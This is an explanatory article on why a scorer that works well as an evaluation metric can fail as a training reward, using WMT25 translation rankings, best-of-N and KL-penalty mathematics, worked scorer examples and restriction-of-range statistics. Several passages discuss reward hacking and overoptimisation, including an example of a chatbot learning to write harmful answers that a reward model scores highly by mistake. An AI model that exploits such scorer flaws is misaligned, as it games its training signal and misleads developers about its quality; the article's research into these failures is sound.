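# Why a good evaluation metric and a good training reward need not coincide

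## What is the difference between scoring outputs to judge them and scoring them to train on?

Developers of language models rely on automatic scorers because human raters are slow and expensive. A *scorer* is any function that gives an output a number. Developers can use it as an *evaluation metric*, to compare outputs or whole systems without changing them. They can also use it as a *training reward*, in which case a training algorithm adjusts the model to increase its scores, so the model comes to produce more of whatever scores highly. A scorer that does well as a metric often does reasonably well as a reward too, but the two uses depend on different properties of the scorer.

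Closely related scorers have recently been used in both roles in machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the 2025 entries automatically, combining five scores for most language pairs. Three came from neural networks that imitate human quality ratings, among them XCOMET-XL. The other two came from GEMBA, a prompt that asks a general-purpose language model to grade a translation. Tencent's entry, the 7-billion-parameter Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in all but one language pair.

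Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported a different order in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, after human annotators had graded the leading entries in 16 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of them. Human raters gave Tencent's system 63.2 points out of 100 for translation into Icelandic and gave Gemini 77.6. For translation into Japanese, Tencent's system scored 79.9 and Gemini 85.8, and several other systems also finished ahead of Tencent's.

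Tencent had trained its model on metrics closely related to the organisers' own. The reward in the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) included XCOMET-XXL, from the same family as XCOMET-XL, and GEMBA-style grades from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The team justified XCOMET-XXL by its record as a metric, citing its wide use and high correlation with human assessments. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the gap between the automatic and human rankings. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since the competition included no copy of the same model trained with a different reward. The training didn't ruin the system, which was the best entry among small open-weight models in 10 language pairs and which human raters put above Gemini for translation into Chinese. But it made the automatic ranking a less useful measure of this system.

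Judging outputs with a metric related to the reward, rather than the reward itself, gives less protection against distorted scores than one might hope. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that selecting translations with one neural metric also distorts the scores of other metrics that correlate with it. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have humans evaluate all entries except obviously broken ones, without a preliminary automatic ranking.

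Ranking outputs of mixed quality and picking out the best ones are different tasks. Four translations of one sentence, A, B, C and D from best to worst, form six pairs. A scorer that swaps A and B but gets everything else right orders five of the six pairs correctly, but its top choice is B. A second scorer that puts A first and the other three in reverse order gets only three pairs right, no better than chance, but its top choice is the best translation. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for scorers of research ideas, reports both numbers for sets of four: the share of pairs in the right order, and how often the best idea is ranked first. If B is nearly as good as A, the first scorer's mistake matters little. How often such mistakes matter much has to be measured.

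### Terms

A *prompt* $x$ is the input to a language model. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. These probabilities form a distribution that training can change, called a *policy* and written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

*True quality*, $q(x,y)$, is what we want from an output. A *proxy*, $r(x,y)$, is a scorer that stands in for it. Even rewards that look objective are usually proxies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that unit tests check code incompletely and that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps.

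A *reward model* is trained, usually on human or AI preferences between outputs, to supply a training reward. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare outputs. GEMBA uses a language model as an AI judge. An AI judge can also supply a reward. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes one used to train Tencent's next translation model, which grades accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit and combines the grades into the reward. To measure a proxy's errors, researchers often use a stronger scorer, the *reference scorer*, as a stand-in for true quality. Much of the literature calls this the "gold reward".

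Two kinds of figure summarise how well a proxy agrees with true quality. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of output pairs that the proxy puts in the correct order. For a pair in which $y^+$ is truly better than $y^-$, the usual count is

$$
\text{acc}(y^+,y^-)=\begin{cases}1 & r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)\\ 0.5 & r(x,y^+)=r(x,y^-)\\ 0 & r(x,y^+)<r(x,y^-)\end{cases}
$$

averaged over all pairs, so that guessing gives 0.5. Some benchmarks are stricter and give credit only when the preferred output beats several worse ones at once, which is closer to asking for the best. *Correlation* runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how nearly the proxy's scores and true quality fall on a straight line, while Spearman and Kendall correlation look only at the order.

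The simplest way to optimise for a score is *best-of-N*, which samples N outputs for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Translation teams use similar methods in competition. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generate a pool of candidate translations for each source segment and have AI judges compare them in pairs, round-robin style. On the previous year's test data, this beat ordinary best-of-N, which scores each candidate separately.

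*Policy gradient* methods do change the model. They raise the probability of outputs that score above average and lower the probability of the rest. Shang and colleagues write this out for a simplified policy with a single prompt. Each output has a logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, and in the simplest case the logit of output $y$ changes at the rate

$$
\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),
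$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. Suppose the average is 0.6. An output that scores 0.7 gains probability. Later in training the average has reached 0.8, and now the same output loses. So the bar rises as the policy improves, and the scorer increasingly has to sort good outputs from slightly better ones.

The factor $\pi(y)$ also matters, because an output that the policy almost never produces barely affects training. From these two facts, Shang and colleagues conclude that many scoring errors are harmless. If an output scores below the initial average, it usually doesn't matter how wrong its score is, unless the output was actually the best one available. The derivation assumes exact gradients and a much simpler model than a real network, though their experiments with language models suggest something similar.

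Most current systems apply a version of this idea called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Tencent also used. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes GRPO as sampling a group of outputs for one prompt and normalising their rewards within that group. Whether training makes an output more or less likely depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group, regardless of the scores on other prompts.

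Training often includes a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from that of the starting model $\pi_0$. The training algorithm then maximises

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),
$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ and $\beta$ sets the price. A measurement is *on-policy* if it uses outputs sampled from the model in training, as opposed to outputs from other models or from people.

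Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Its most important form in training is *overoptimisation*, where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

### Two research fields with one job

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that people who build metrics and people who build reward models mostly don't read each other's work, though one would expect them to if metrics and rewards are the same kind of object. This position paper from Bloomberg rests partly on a count of citations. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, which gave about 10,000 citations per field and year. A citation counted towards metric research if the cited title or abstract contained "metric", and towards reward-model research if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of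 citations crossed from one field to the other. Almost 40% of citations in reward-model research were to work in the same field, compared with 15–20% in metric research.

The exact numbers deserve little weight, as Gehrmann concedes. The count misses papers on automatic evaluation that never use the word "metric", and it includes many reinforcement learning papers that use the word "policy" but are unrelated to reward models. But the pattern held across years and with smaller samples of papers, so the separation is probably real.

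Two small experiments in the same paper suggest that the separation has drawbacks. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation questions of a reward-model benchmark. Each question asks which of two translations human raters scored higher. CometKiwi chose correctly 86% of the time from English into Chinese, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o, and 68% against 61% from English into German. It did much worse than GPT-4o into English (59% against 77% from Chinese), so the older metric is not better in general. Still, a scorer from one field can compete at the other field's task, and nobody had included it as a baseline.

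The second experiment had the opposite result. Gehrmann asked several large language models whether a summary was attributable to its source article, using 7,793 examples with human judgments. The models' answers correlated with the human judgments at 0.42 to 0.50, while a metric trained for the task reached 0.59.

Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods and test data, yet still holds that neither kind of scorer can replace the other. There are three reasons:

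- Goodhart's law applies to both. A scorer may track human preferences well over common cases and diverge from them in the tail, which Gehrmann describes as rarely seen inputs.
- If the fields merged completely, a few benchmarks could end up dictating what everyone optimises.
- Reward models often encode one organisation's policies, such as which requests a model should refuse. A metric should mean the same thing wherever people use it.

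The second and third reasons concern institutions, and they would stand even if a scorer were equally accurate everywhere. Only the first concerns the scorer's errors, and Gehrmann supports it with earlier work, not a new experiment. The tail in question also differs slightly from the one that matters most for optimisation, the *upper tail*, which is the small fraction of outputs with the highest scores. The two overlap to the extent that optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs unlike any that the scorer's developers had seen, but an ordinary output can also be in the upper tail.

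Gehrmann raises a more technical difference when discussing testing. Metric researchers distinguish *system-level* tests, which check whether average scores rank whole systems correctly, from *segment-level* tests, which check whether scores rank individual outputs correctly. A scorer can pass the first and do badly on the second. Suppose its error on each segment is random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaged over 330 segments, roughly the number in WMT25's main English test sets, the error shrinks to about half a point, which is small enough to separate most systems. Best-of-N chooses among translations of a single segment, so there is no averaging across segments and each score carries the full 10 points of noise.

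A scorer can also do poorly as an evaluation metric because of errors that don't affect training. If it gives every translation of a difficult sentence 10 points too few, it will correlate poorly over the pooled test set, but GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the error.

### Where the two uses come apart

A scorer's value as a metric and its value as a reward can diverge in four ways:

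1. The scorer's errors may lie mostly among good outputs, where optimisation needs it, or mostly among poor ones, where an overall accuracy figure counts them just the same.
2. Two scorers can put outputs in the same order but space their scores differently, and the spread over a policy's likely outputs (the *reward variance*) affects how training proceeds.
3. An evaluation may compare outputs across many prompts, while best-of-N and GRPO compare outputs for the same prompt.
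4. The outputs in the test may not resemble the ones that optimisation will produce.

In practice, a judge can be better than another at ordering outputs but worse at spacing their scores. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two AI judges on 56 graded cases from WebShop, a simulated shopping site for AI agents. The judge that ordered the cases slightly better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.410 against 0.370, was further from the true scores, with an average error of 0.336 against 0.288. Its scores tended to jump between low and high values. With so few cases, the difference in ordering could easily be noise, but the difference in error is firmer.

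Different training methods also need different things from a scorer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) tested language models as evaluators of code that other models had written. For filtering, where developers train only on outputs that score above a threshold, letting few bad samples through matters more than keeping every good one. One evaluator did worse than another on the ranking measures but produced a filtered set of comparable quality, so better ranking did not guarantee better filtering. Reinforcement learning, according to the paper, needs both consistent ranking and scores far enough apart to give different outputs different gradients. On that view, ordinary ranking measures keep much of their value for training, though how much they miss is an open question.

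## Can a scorer that ranks most outputs correctly fail to find the best ones?

Yes, and a made-up example is enough to prove it. Take a single prompt and suppose that the true quality $q$ of the starting model's outputs is uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the outputs lie between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Two scorers grade these outputs:

$$
r_A(q)=\begin{cases}q & q\le 0.9\\ 1.9-q & q>0.9\end{cases}
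\qquad
r_B(q)=\begin{cases}0.9-q & q\le 0.9\\ q & q>0.9\end{cases}
$$

Scorer A scores the lower nine tenths of outputs correctly but reverses the order within the top tenth. An output of quality 0.99 gets a score of 0.91, and an output of quality 0.91 gets 0.99. Scorer B orders the top tenth correctly and places all of it above the rest, but reverses the order within the lower nine tenths. An output of quality 0.85 gets 0.05 from B, and one of quality 0.05 gets 0.85.

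An ordinary benchmark would rate A far above B, whether it measured ranking accuracy or correlation with true quality. A gets a pair wrong only when both outputs come from the top tenth, which happens for $0.1^2=1\%$ of random pairs, so its accuracy is 99%. B gets a pair wrong whenever both outputs come from the lower nine tenths, which happens for $0.9^2=81\%$ of pairs, so its accuracy is 19%, far worse than guessing. The correlation with true quality is 0.998 for A and −0.46 for B.

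### Choosing the best of N

To work out how good the winning output is in best-of-N, we first replace each score with its quantile $u$, the share of the starting model's outputs for this prompt that score lower, so an output at $u=0.95$ outscores 95% of them. If no scores tie, the quantiles of random outputs are uniform between 0 and 1, however the raw scores are distributed.

The winner's quantile is below $u$ only if all N outputs fall below $u$, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the winner's quantile, $Nu^{N-1}$. Now let $Q(u)$ be the mean true quality of outputs at score quantile $u$. Averaging it over all the places where the winner might land gives

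$$
V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du,
$$

where $V(N)$ is the expected true quality of the output that best-of-N keeps. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set the problem up in quantiles this way. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the identity in the form above and describe it as standard. It needs independent samples and scores without ties, but it makes no assumption about what kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

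Raw scores don't appear in the formula. Any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the selected output unchanged, so everything that matters about the scorer is in the curve $Q(u)$. A perfect scorer has $Q(u)=u$, which gives $V(N)=N/(N+1)$. In the example, both scorers' values are already uniform, so the quantile is just the score. Scorer A has $Q(u)=u$ up to 0.9 and $1.9-u$ above that. Scorer B has $Q(u)=0.9-u$ up to 0.9 and $u$ above. Doing the integrals gives

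$$
V_A(N)=1.9\,(1-0.9^N)-\frac{N}{N+1}\,\bigl(1-2\cdot 0.9^{N+1}\bigr),
\qquad
V_B(N)=\frac{N-(N-1)\,0.9^{N+1}}{N+1}.
$$

For comparison, an output picked at random has an expected quality of 0.5.

| N | Chance that the winner is in the scorer's top tenth | Scorer A | Scorer B | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0.666 | 0.424 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.899 | 0.652 | 0.909 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.926 | 0.932 | 0.968 |
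| 64 | 99.9% | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.985 |

So A, the better metric, is also the better selector when N is small, but B overtakes it at N = 29.

The row for N = 2 shows why ranking accuracy misses this. Ranking accuracy measures how often a scorer picks the better of two random outputs, which is exactly the task at N = 2. A picks the wrong one 1% of the time, and the two outputs then differ by only 1/30 on average, so its expected loss is 0.0003. B picks the wrong one 81% of the time and loses 0.3 on average when it does. By N = 64, however, the chosen output almost always comes from the tenth that the scorer ranks highest, so B's mistakes about the other nine tenths have almost no effect on which output is chosen.

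A's curve peaks at 0.926 when N = 25, then falls towards 0.9, because a very large sample nearly always contains an output of quality just above 0.9, which A scores highest. From N = 2 to N = 5, B does worse than a random pick, but it improves from then on. Khalaf and colleagues call the first shape "reward hacking" and the second "reward grokking". The other two shapes they list are steady improvement and immediate decline.

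Gui and colleagues give a formula for what one more sample is worth:

$$
V(N+1)-V(N)=\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).
$$

An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the current winner lies below $u$ and the new output above it, and $dQ(u)$ is the change in true quality at $u$. The factor is largest at $u=N/(N+1)$, so the effect of adding a 10th sample depends mostly on how $Q$ changes around the 90th percentile, and the effect of adding a 64th depends mostly on how it changes around the 98th.

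From this, Gui and colleagues show that $V(N)$ can't change direction more often than $Q(u)$ does. A's curve goes up and then down because its $Q$ does. Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that $V(N)$ can have at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality. This is false in general. If $Q(u)=u-u^{10}+u^{100}$, then

$$
V(N)=\frac{N}{N+1}-\frac{N}{N+10}+\frac{N}{N+100},
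$$

which climbs to 0.55 at N = 4, drops to 0.45 around N = 26 and then climbs again. The difference matters in practice, because someone who sees quality start to fall can't conclude that a larger N would only make it worse unless they know that $Q$ has a single peak.

Suppose two scorers have the same $Q$ except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores. If quality is on a scale from 0 to 1, their values of $V(N)$ differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$. For a defect confined to the top 1% of scores, this limit is 0.02 at N = 2, about 0.10 at N = 10 and 0.47 at N = 64. A scorer with such a defect can pass every check at N = 10 and still fail badly at N = 64.

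Khalaf and colleagues tested something close to scorer A on real model outputs. They had Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, write 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and scored them with a reward model of the same size. They then set the true reward equal to this proxy score, except among the top few per cent of responses, where they made it fall as the proxy score rose. True reward under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, a selection rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest did better than best-of-N. With its strength well chosen, this rule earned about 10% more true reward from roughly N = 50 onwards. Because Khalaf and colleagues built the reversal in by hand, the experiment measures the harm such an error does, but not how often reward models make it.

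### Training with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ maximises

$$
\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],
$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},
\qquad
Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.
$$

To see why, solve the definition of $\pi^*$ for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Put that into the objective, and the whole expression becomes

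$$
\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).
$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. This result is older than language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from it to derive a training method that needs no separate reward model.

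The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score. People often call this *exponential tilting*. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a steeper tilt. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor for an output that scores 1.0 is 2.7 times the factor for an output that scores 0.9. At $\beta=0.02$, it is 148 times as large.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this formula to ask which scoring errors matter. They write the proxy as a function of true quality, $r=f(q)$, so $f$ is the identity for a perfect scorer and a scrambled version of it for a bad one. Under the optimal policy, expected true quality is a weighted average over the starting model's outputs:

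$$
\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[q\,e^{f(q)/\beta}\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{f(q)/\beta}\bigr]}.
$$

Their Theorem 1 assumes that true quality is uniform between 0 and 1 under the starting model, and that the proxy's scores are uniform too. Substituting $u=f(q)$ then gives both halves of the theorem. Write $\lambda=1/\beta$ for short. After training, the probability density of an output's score is

$$
w(u)=\frac{\lambda e^{\lambda u}}{e^{\lambda}-1},
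$$

so the trained policy has an expected true quality of

$$
\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du.
$$

Its KL divergence from the starting model comes to

$$
\frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}}-1+\log\frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda}-1}.
$$

The KL formula does not contain $f$, so for a given $\beta$, every scorer that meets the assumptions produces a policy with the same KL divergence from the starting model. The comparison between scorers is therefore fair, since they differ only in the expected true quality of the trained policy's outputs. Because quality is uniformly distributed, this expected quality is also the win rate, the probability that an output of the trained policy beats a random output of the starting model.

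The expression for quality closely resembles the best-of-N integral. $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of an output that scores $u$, so it plays the part of $Q(u)$, and the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ has given way to one proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. Both weights pile up near $u=1$. Scorers A and B therefore trade places again, this time at about $\beta=0.033$:

| β | KL divergence | Scorer A | Scorer B | Perfect scorer |
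|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.900 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.919 | 0.974 | 0.980 |

These numbers are similar to those for best-of-N with N equal to about $1/\beta$, and the KL divergence of best-of-N explains why. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that best-of-N moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, and close to that limit when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice. By that formula, $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to N = 9 and $\beta=0.02$ to N = 49. Best-of-9 gives 0.892 for A and 0.621 for B, while best-of-49 gives 0.919 and 0.975.

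The match is looser at small N, as the figures for B show. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports a similar example, in which best-of-N falls visibly short of the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence until N is around 50.

### Which errors matter most

Zhang and colleagues computed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence for several kinds of proxy. One was correct, one reversed the whole order, and the others reversed the order only within the top c% of outputs or only within the worst c%. Scorer A is their "top c% wrong" pattern with c at 10, and scorer B is "worst c% wrong" with c at 90.

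Proxies that misranked the top outputs looked acceptable while the KL divergence was small, but their win rate collapsed as it grew. A proxy that correctly ranked only about the top 10% of outputs came close to the optimal curve at moderate KL. Zhang and colleagues varied this percentage and found that ranking about the top 40% correctly was enough for near-optimal results.

B's gap to the perfect scorer depends heavily on the KL divergence. It is 0.258 at a KL of 1.30 and only 0.006 at 2.91. If B ranks 40% of outputs correctly instead of 10%, it reaches 0.893 at $\beta=0.1$, against 0.900 for the perfect scorer. So a developer who plans to train only lightly needs a scorer that ranks a larger share of outputs correctly.

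No scorer that orders the top tenth correctly and places it above everything else gives a lower result than B. The weights $e^{u/\beta}$ increase with the score, and B reverses the order of the remaining outputs, so the best of them get the smallest weights. Under the theorem's assumptions, every scorer that gets the top tenth right therefore gives a result of at least 0.974 at $\beta=0.02$.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their sweep that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in the "high-reward region", and that ranking high-quality outputs accurately is enough for a reward to guide training well. Mathematically, however, the region that matters is where the *proxy's* scores are high, because the exponential weight depends on those scores, and that region can contain terrible outputs. The sweep includes a proxy that reverses the whole order, and so scores the worst outputs highest,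 but no proxy that ranks most outputs correctly and puts only a few terrible ones at the top. In the "worst c% wrong" pattern, the misgraded outputs change places with each other but never rise above the best ones.

Scorer C shows what happens when they do. It orders everything correctly, except that it places the worst 1% of outputs above all the others:

$$
r_C(q)=\begin{cases}q+0.99 & q<0.01\\ q-0.01 & q\ge 0.01\end{cases}
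$$

C satisfies every assumption of Theorem 1. It misranks a pair only when exactly one of the two outputs is in the worst 1%, so its ranking accuracy is 98%. It also orders the top tenth of outputs perfectly. Yet best-of-64 with C has an expected quality of 0.520, barely better than a random pick, because the selected output comes from the worst 1% in 47% of cases. Training with C at $\beta=0.02$ reaches 0.597, compared with 0.919 for A.

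A only confuses excellent outputs with very good ones, so its results never fall below 0.9 once N is large, while C's fall almost to zero as N grows. Yet C would pass a test that measures only how well a scorer separates good outputs from better ones. A scorer is safe to optimise only if it ranks the best outputs correctly and scores everything else below them.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general theorem behind this example. If a reward model's average error is small enough, the resulting policy is guaranteed to have low regret, meaning its true reward is close to the best achievable. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have an error that small and still produce a policy with high regret. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem.

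The reassuring half of the result is hard to use. Lukas Fluri explains in a summary on the forum LessWrong that the error has to be small relative to the probability of the rarest case in the data. A language model can produce an enormous number of outputs, most of them extremely unlikely, so no realistic amount of data would get the error that low.

He illustrates the other half with a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space are extremely rare in the reward model's training data. The reward model can then score such answers highly with almost no effect on its average error, and a policy trained to maximise the reward may learn to write them. This reward model has the same flaw as scorer C, but it affects a much smaller fraction of outputs than 1%.

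These are worst-case results, as Fluri says. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits the data, even one that no actual training procedure would produce. Gui and colleagues looked at how often real reward models fail severely. They tested 13 models on five kinds of task and checked whether outputs in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average output. This happened in six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, so such failures were rare among these models, at least with 32 samples per prompt. The check would miss errors like A's or C's, though, because the outputs in A's top eighth have an average quality of 0.94 and those in C's have 0.87, against 0.5 overall.

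### What the result assumes

Theorem 1 treats the proxy as a function of true quality, so equally good outputs always get the same score. Real scores also depend on length, style and much else. The best-of-N identity still holds, because $Q(u)$ is already an average over all outputs with a given score. The theorem's formula for quality also holds if $Q(u)$ replaces $f^{-1}(u)$ and the scores are still uniform. But the set of plausible curves changes. If scores are noisy, some of the highest ones go to outputs that were lucky, so a scorer can't rank its top tenth perfectly. How much quality suffers at the extreme then depends on how the noise is distributed.

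The assumption of uniform quality is weaker than it sounds, because one can always measure an output's quality by the share of the starting model's outputs that it beats. If there are no ties, that measure is uniform by construction. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption partly because it makes expected quality the same as win rate. But a developer may care about something other than win rate. If outputs at the 91st and 99th percentiles are equally useful, A's mistake does no practical harm.

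Tasks where an answer either passes or fails show this clearly. Suppose first that the better half of the starting model's outputs pass (those with $q>0.5$), and keep the same two scorers. A shuffles only the top tenth of outputs, all of which pass, so it does exactly as well as a perfect scorer at every N. B is much worse, with a 65% chance of a passing answer at N = 10 compared with 99.9% for A, and it never overtakes A.

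If the task is harder and only outputs with $q>0.95$ pass, B becomes as good as a perfect scorer, with a 40% chance of success at N = 10 and 96% at N = 64. A's chance of success is 25% at N = 10 but only 3.6% at N = 64, which is worse than the 5% of a random pick, because A ranks outputs that narrowly fail above ones that pass. The case for checking a scorer's accuracy on the top outputs is therefore strongest when good outputs are rare, and it can disappear when the starting model already succeeds half the time.

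Matching N to $\beta$ can also fail for pass-or-fail tasks. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-N returns the good one with probability $1-2^{-N}$. The KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the usual formula for it keeps growing with N.

Theorem 1 assumes uniform scores as well as uniform quality. The assumption about scores hardly matters for best-of-N, which uses only their order. In training, two scorers that rank outputs identically but have different gaps between scores lead to different policies for the same $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Stretching or squeezing the scores does change it. If A and B spread their scores differently, they would no longer move the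 policy the same distance, and comparing them at equal $\beta$ would be misleading.

The assumption that training reaches the exact optimum is probably the furthest from practice. Khalaf and colleagues point out that sampling even one token from the tilted distribution would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Real training takes many small steps based on small groups of samples. In a group of eight outputs from the starting model, there is a 57% chance that at least one belongs to the top tenth, but only a 19% chance that two or more do. So at the start of training, A ranks about four in five groups in exactly the right order, and its only possible error in those groups is to score a single excellent output up to 0.1 too high or too low. B puts several outputs in the wrong order in nearly every group.

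*CARE* (2026), a method that revises the grading criteria while the model trains, analyses training steps that multiply each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. When the scorer changes from step to step, its errors add up in the final policy. A mistake about outputs that repeatedly score near the top can eventually reverse their true order, even if the scorer stays accurate about poor outputs. *CARE* therefore argues that the scorer must remain accurate about the top outputs throughout training.

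With a fixed scorer, the same updates take the policy through every level of tilt from none to the final one. With scorer B, the outputs therefore get worse before they get better. Average true quality starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.45, and returns to 0.5 only when the tilt is equivalent to $\beta=0.19$. It then rises to 0.642 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.974 at $\beta=0.02$. A developer who checked the outputs early would have good reason to stop the run and discard B. With A, the developer would see the model improving almost as fast at that stage as it would with a perfect reward.

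## Why do standard accuracy and correlation figures hide weakness among good outputs?

Scorer A made all its errors in the top tenth of outputs, but real scorers' errors are rarely so concentrated. A scorer whose errors are the same size everywhere can also do well on a standard test and then choose badly among good outputs. The cause may be the range of quality in the test, the mixing of different prompts, or scores too coarse to separate similar outputs.

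### A narrow range of quality

Suppose a score is a linear function of true quality plus noise,

$$
s=a+bq+e,
$$

where the noise $e$ has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every output. If quality has a standard deviation of $S$ in the test set, the squared correlation between score and quality is

$$
r^2=\frac{b^2S^2}{b^2S^2+\sigma^2}.
$$

Now keep only outputs of similar quality, so that the standard deviation of quality shrinks to $kS$ while the noise stays the same. Solving the equation above for $\sigma^2$ and putting the result into the same expression with $kS$ in place of $S$ gives the new correlation:

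$$
r'=\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}.
$$

With $r=0.8$ and $k=0.25$, this comes to $0.2/\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.32. If quality and noise follow normal distributions, ranking accuracy equals $\tfrac12+\arcsin(r)/\pi$, so accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. The scorer is as noisy as before, but the outputs are closer together in quality.

Statisticians call this effect *restriction of range*. According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the formula requires that the relationship be linear with constant scatter and that selection depend on one variable alone. The formula also works in reverse, according to R Documentation's *rangeCorrection*, to estimate the correlation in a full population from a narrow sample.

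Entrance exams show the same effect, as their scores often correlate poorly with later results among the students who were admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for selection by how well it predicts the order of merit among those selected. People who optimise against a scorer risk the opposite mistake of using a correlation measured over the full range to judge how well the scorer will rank outputs within a narrow group.

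So a low correlation among good outputs means that the scorer will often choose the wrong one, but it doesn't show that the scorer makes larger errors there. These wrong choices matter less because the outputs differ less. With $k=0.25$, even a perfect scorer would gain only a quarter as much from choosing among them.

### What translation metrics show

WMT runs a competition between translation systems and another between metrics, which it tests against human scores. In 2019 the organisers ranked the translation systems by human score and recomputed each metric's correlation as they dropped the worst systems one by one. Over all systems, the leading metrics reached correlations as high as 0.9. In seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the group shrank, and it was near zero or negative when only four systems were left.

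Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, checked whether metrics get worse as translations get better. They doubted it, partly because the pattern was inconsistent. Of the four language pairs with systems close to human quality, the correlation fell for two, held steady for English to Russian and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

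Mathur and colleagues then kept the number of systems fixed and moved a window from the worst systems to the best. With four systems at a time, the results were erratic. BLEU, an old metric that counts short word sequences shared with a human translation, correlated perfectly with human scores for the German-to-English systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation for the top four was −1. Larger windows gave steadier results but no consistent trend with quality. They concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle the question this way.

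Outliers turned out to matter a great deal. One terrible system can produce a high correlation by itself, since almost any metric will give it a low score. Mathur and colleagues removed systems whose human scores were far from the median and recalculated. From English to German, this removed two of 22 systems:

| Metric | All systems | Without the two outliers | Formula with k = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
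| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

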